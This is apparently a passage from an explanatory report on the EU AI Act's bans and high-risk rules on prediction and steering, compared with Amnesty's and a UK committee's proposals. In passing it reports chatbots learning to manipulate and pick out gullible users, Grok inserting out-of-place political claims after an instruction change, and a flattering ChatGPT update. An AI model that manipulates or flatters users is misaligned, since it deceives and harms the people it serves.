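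In 2017 SCL's director, Alexander Nix, certified that the company had deleted the Facebook data, but the ICO found that staff were confused about how well the deletion had worked. SCL had also discussed repeating Kogan's survey to train its own models, and deleting the Facebook data would not have prevented that. The ICO said it made sure, where necessary, that models and other products of the data were also destroyed.

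When Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, he gained control of its records and of a ranking algorithm that can shift political opinions, and its users had no vote on the sale.

Chatbots are even easier to repurpose. Many of the models in the persuasion experiments were general-purpose assistants that researchers turned into persuaders with written instructions. Velez and colleagues recount that in May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. Users noticed because the claims were out of place, but a slight slant in answers about tax or immigration would be much harder to spot.

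Two kinds of protection are therefore needed. Lists and personal profiles depend on stored records, so deleting the records and binding future owners to any limits on their use would remove much of the danger. Deletion does much less to limit a persuasive chatbot, because personal information added less than half a point to its effect. The main protection against a change in the chatbot's purpose is for outsiders to keep testing what it tells people.

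## The European Union's AI Act and the choice to ban uses

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, mainly by what people use them for. It bans a short list of practices and allows a longer list of "high-risk" uses if the organisations involved meet certain requirements. For a third group, it requires only transparency, such as telling people they are talking to a machine. It does not regulate the rest.

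Article 5 lists the illegal practices, and four of its original eight bans directly concern prediction and steering. They apply to "providers", who develop a system or have it developed, and to "deployers", the organisations that use it. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) give examples of what each ban covers and what it does not. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, and each case would depend on its facts.

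| Ban | Example inside the ban | Example outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | A well-being chatbot that pushes users into dangerous amounts of exercise | A chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help users stop smoking |
| Exploiting vulnerability | An algorithm that aims adverts for predatory loans at people in poor postcodes | Adverts aimed at people by phone model or travel habits |
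| Social scoring | A city that scores residents partly on late library books and withdraws benefits from low scorers | An insurer that charges drivers more, in proportion to the risk, when a device in the car records speeding |
| Predicting crime | Police who predict terrorism from age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status | Police who use AI to investigate two robbery suspects already known to have discussed buying weapons online |

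### Manipulation and ordinary persuasion

The ban on manipulation applies only to systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must have the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour by appreciably weakening their ability to make an informed decision, leading them to make a decision they otherwise would not have made. That decision must cause someone significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

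A company can break the ban without meaning to, because either the aim or the effect is enough. The European Commission mentions systems that learn to manipulate people because training on human feedback rewards this, as happened with the simulated users in Williams and colleagues' experiment. A company has a defence if the manipulation was incidental and it had taken suitable precautions. The ban applies only if harm is at least likely. The chatbot for smokers uses a technique on the forbidden list, but it is not banned because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the user's health improves.

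Ordinary advertising is legal, even when AI personalises it. According to the Commission, people who persuade others are open about their aims, give accurate information and leave them able to judge for themselves. A seller that secretly reads customers' emotions, and offers them higher prices when they are most likely to buy, is manipulating them. But the seller would break the ban only if the harm was significant.

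The harm condition makes the ban poorly suited to political steering. The European Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. Wider harm to society can add to these, and the number of people affected matters, but the effect on each individual must still be material and significant. A feed that moves millions of people's opinions slightly, as X's algorithm did, would probably escape the ban. A chatbot whose owner used it to change 1% of votes might also escape, because it would be hard to name a voter who had suffered significant harm.

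Other EU laws cover part of this gap. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks that their recommenders pose to society. Under a separate regulation, political advertisers can use personal data to target people online only if the data came from those people and they gave explicit consent. Cambridge Analytica's data on the friends of quiz-takers would have failed both conditions. Neither law requires proof that a particular person was manipulated, so both are better suited to addressing small effects on many people.

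### Exploiting vulnerability

The second ban covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Like the first, it applies only if the system aims to distort people's behaviour or has that effect, and significant harm is likely. But nobody has to show that the system weakened a person's ability to make an informed decision, because people in these groups are presumed to be less able to protect themselves already. One of the European Commission's examples is a toy that offers children digital rewards for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture or handling sharp objects.

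The list of vulnerabilities is short, and the Commission excludes loneliness because anyone may experience it. The list would also not cover the gullible and overdependent users whom Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to pick out, unless their gullibility came from age, disability or poverty. To protect them, a regulator would have to use the general ban on manipulation, which has an extra condition. A system that disadvantages poor people by accident does not exploit them in the Act's sense, but it may begin to do so if its owner knows that it discriminates unlawfully and is likely to cause serious harm, and does nothing.

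### Social scoring

The AI Act's ban on social scoring covers private companies as well as governments. It applies when a system evaluates people over a period of time, using their social behaviour or personal characteristics, and the score leads to worse treatment. The treatment is banned only if it happens in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or if it is unjustified or out of proportion to what the person did.

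Many welfare-fraud models could meet the first part of this definition, because the European Commission counts selecting someone for an extra inspection as worse treatment, even if the inspection does no damage. Their legality then depends largely on the data they use. A welfare agency breaks the ban if it estimates the risk of fraud from a claimant's internet connection, social media behaviour or spouse's nationality. It may use lawfully collected data that are relevant to the benefit. Amsterdam's Smart Check, which relied on facts such as assets and earlier benefits, would probably have passed even though it wrongly flagged some groups more than others, because unequal errors are mainly a matter for discrimination law.

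When a regulator checks a score, the provider and deployer must show that it is legitimate, uses relevant data and leads to proportionate treatment. Wang and colleagues wanted owners to supply such proof before anyone used the system, but under the Act, providers and deployers may not have to produce it until a regulator asks.

### Predicting crime

The fourth ban forbids using AI to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime, if the assessment is based solely on profiling or on the person's traits and characteristics. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone. The ban does not cover AI that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity. The ban reflects the principle that the authorities should judge people on what they have done.

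The ban covers only predictions based "solely" on a profile, but an agency cannot avoid it by adding a token fact, because the European Commission requires any other element to be real, substantial and meaningful. The Commission thinks the ban would probably cover a police tool that rates children as future offenders because a sibling or friend has a high score. Chicago's first list also scored people by their connections, but it predicted victims, so the ban might not have applied to it.

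The ban also does not cover forecasts of where crime will happen, predictions about companies, or predictions of administrative offences, such as minor traffic violations or some tax irregularities. It does not apply to a bank that screens customers only to protect its own money.

A judge may also use a risk tool to help decide whether to detain a defendant before trial, even if the developers trained the tool on age, income and employment as well as criminal history. The Commission allows this because the judge's decision must also rest on legal grounds for detention. Tools such as COMPAS could therefore be legal in Europe. The ban protects people from suspicion based only on a profile, but it doesn't require anyone to check whether the prediction is accurate, or whether a judge who has seen a high score still weighs the facts independently.

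### High-risk uses and intended purpose

Most systems that narrowly avoid a ban fall into the high-risk tier. This tier includes scores used for public benefits, credit, health and life insurance, hiring and policing. Providers have to manage risks, control the quality of their data, explain how the system works and make human oversight possible. Deployers have to follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the training and authority to stop the system. Some deployers must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights. The owner of a benefits score could meet all these duties without learning whether the score did any good, because none of them requires a trial that measures outcomes.

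The duties that apply to a system depend largely on its "intended purpose", which the Act defines as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. An organisation that turns a general chatbot into a tool for scoring benefit claims changes the chatbot's purpose and takes over the provider's duties. Under the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the original developer normally has to help by handing over documents and giving technical access, but it can avoid this duty by clearly stating, for example in its terms of use, that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

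Two rules limit the effect of such wording by considering what a system could do as well as what its maker says it is for. Providers have to plan for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and they may not sell a system that is reasonably likely to behave in a forbidden way. The European Commission expects chatbot providers to build in safeguards against harmful manipulation before release. For deployers, the bans cover any misuse, foreseeable or not. For example, another part of Article 5 forbids employers from using AI to read workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, and this applies regardless of their contract with the developer.

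Two bans added in 2026 come closer to regulating capabilities. They cover realistic sexual images or recordings of identifiable people made without their consent, and child sexual abuse material. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bars companies from releasing a system intended to produce such material. It also bars them from releasing a system that lacks adequate safeguards and would foreseeably and repeatably produce the material without significant technical modification. A company can therefore break the law before any customer has misused its product. The regulation still lets developers build the underlying ability to generate images.

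### The national security exemption

The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption depends on the system's purpose, not on who runs it, so it can cover a private company working for an intelligence agency. If police use the same system for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies to that use. A company that sells one product for both purposes also has to comply.

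The boundary between national security and law enforcement may be hard to enforce in practice. The Court of Justice has described national security as protecting the state's essential functions, including against terrorism, and member states define their own essential security interests. The Chinese government also cited terrorism to justify its surveillance in Xinjiang. A European government could not exempt its police just by citing terrorism, because the European Commission treats preventing and investigating crime as law enforcement, and other laws and the courts would still constrain the government. But the AI Act would not apply to an intelligence agency that ranked citizens by their supposed extremism, even though such a ranking could do more harm than almost any welfare score.

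### What applies at the end of 2026

The four bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The two new bans have applied since 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems have not taken effect. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as benefit and hiring scores, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. The European Union postponed the duties partly because the technical standards that companies need and the national bodies that would check compliance were late. For another year, a risk score that is not banned will be subject to data-protection and discrimination law but to none of the high-risk duties.

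One change in the 2026 regulation could help sooner. Testing a model for bias against an ethnic or religious group usually requires knowing who belongs to the group, and data-protection law tightly restricts that information. The amended Act lets many more organisations, including deployers, use it to find and correct bias, if no other data would do and they delete it afterwards. The change gives agencies a clearer legal basis for counting their errors by ethnicity but does not require them to do so.

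National authorities enforce the bans and take complaints from anyone who suspects a violation. They can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission reads the bans narrowly because the penalties are so severe. But each member state decides how far these fines apply to its own public bodies, so the threat of a fine may be weakest for police forces and welfare offices, whose decisions can do the most damage.

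### Amnesty's ban and the British committee's duties

Amnesty International wants a much wider ban. In *Automating Suspicion*, published in June 2026, it defines risk profiling as any assessment of how likely people are to break a law or administrative rule, whether or not it uses machine learning. It calls on states to prohibit the practice in law enforcement, migration and social security. The EU's ban on predicting crime applies to assessments based solely on profiling, while Amnesty objects to decisions based primarily on group probabilities, even when an official makes the final choice. Amnesty's proposal would outlaw most of the fraud scores that the EU would allow subject to obligations.

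Both positions hold that officials should act on a person's own conduct. They differ over whether officials can safely combine evidence of that conduct with a statistical score. Amnesty thinks they can't, because it considers discrimination a core feature of risk profiling and human review an insufficient safeguard. It adds that the risk of committing fraud or a crime cannot be measured reliably, and that governments have published very little evidence that profiling works. But the lack of evidence is a weak reason for a permanent ban, because a future trial might supply it.

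Amnesty also proposes a ban on uses, although it describes the harm as inherent. Outside the three areas, it would allow profiling with safeguards such as transparency, public participation and a way to obtain redress. Amnesty thereby concedes that the severity of the harm depends partly on the setting. The definition would not cover a list used to offer jobs to likely shooting victims, or a score that predicts whether a student will drop out, since neither predicts that anyone will break a rule. It also would not cover feeds or persuasive chatbots.

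The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights focuses more on who is responsible for harm in its September report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). It recommends a dedicated AI law, a new regulator, bans on the most dangerous uses and risk-based rules for the others. Karen Yeung, who wrote *Hypernudge*, advised the inquiry. The committee heard about AI that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities, and AI that flags workers for disciplinary action without good reason. It objects that large developers can pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, which often have less money and are less able to spot problems. It wants responsibility to fall on whoever is best able to prevent the harm.

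The British government may reject the committee's recommendations. The EU already places duties on developers, so the two approaches are closer than they first appear. They differ most over the EU rule that lets a developer avoid helping a high-risk user by forbidding high-risk use in advance. A British law that followed the committee's reasoning could deny this exemption to developers who know that customers ignore the restriction.

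### Regulating uses or capabilities

The main argument for regulating uses is that the same capability can help or harm. In Chicago, a prediction of who would be shot could lead to a job offer or to a visit from the police. A law against making the prediction would have stopped both. It would also have been hard to enforce, because the police could easily have recreated the predictions from their own records. Rules about use can forbid the police visit and allow the job offer.

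But a rule about use protects people only if someone notices the forbidden use in time and can stop it. The deployer knows the most, because it chooses the cut-off and decides what happens to people who score above it, but it also has the most to lose by admitting a fault. Amsterdam tested its own model and stopped within months, while Chicago's police kept their list for more than six years. People who are wrongly investigated may not know that a score was involved, and users of a slanted feed may notice nothing. Regulators that wait for complaints will therefore tend to learn about both decisions and steering after the harm has begun, and about steering later than decisions.

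Developers can act earlier in some cases. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days because it controlled the systems ChatGPT ran on and could change the model for every user at once. A company that has let customers download its model cannot do this. Even a developer that runs its own service may not know whether a customer is using it to read emotions in a workplace or a clinic. The European Commission expects developers to act on misuse they learn about, but does not want them to monitor everything their customers do, which would create another surveillance problem. Duties on developers are therefore most useful for chatbots and feeds that a company operates itself. They add little when a police force or city builds its own scoring system, because the developer and the deployer are the same body.

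The new bans on sexual images suggest a compromise in which developers may keep a capability but must build in safeguards against foreseeable abuse. This works fairly well for images because software can often recognise a forbidden image from its content. But an agency could use the same list of names to help people or to arrest them, and the same persuasive message could be honest campaigning in one conversation and part of a deception in another. Developers can still test whether a system lies or treats vulnerable users differently, but no filter on single outputs will catch most forbidden uses of prediction and steering.

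Some systems are too dangerous to leave alone until someone puts them to a forbidden use. If a government combines records of everyone's movements, calls and religious habits, a later ban on misusing them depends on that government, or its successor, enforcing the ban against itself. Preventing the state from assembling the database would give better protection, even though it would also prevent some legitimate uses. The case for banning the system itself is much weaker for a narrow score built from a few facts about people who have applied for a benefit, because a new owner would have less to misuse and there is more reason to judge the score by what the agency does with it.
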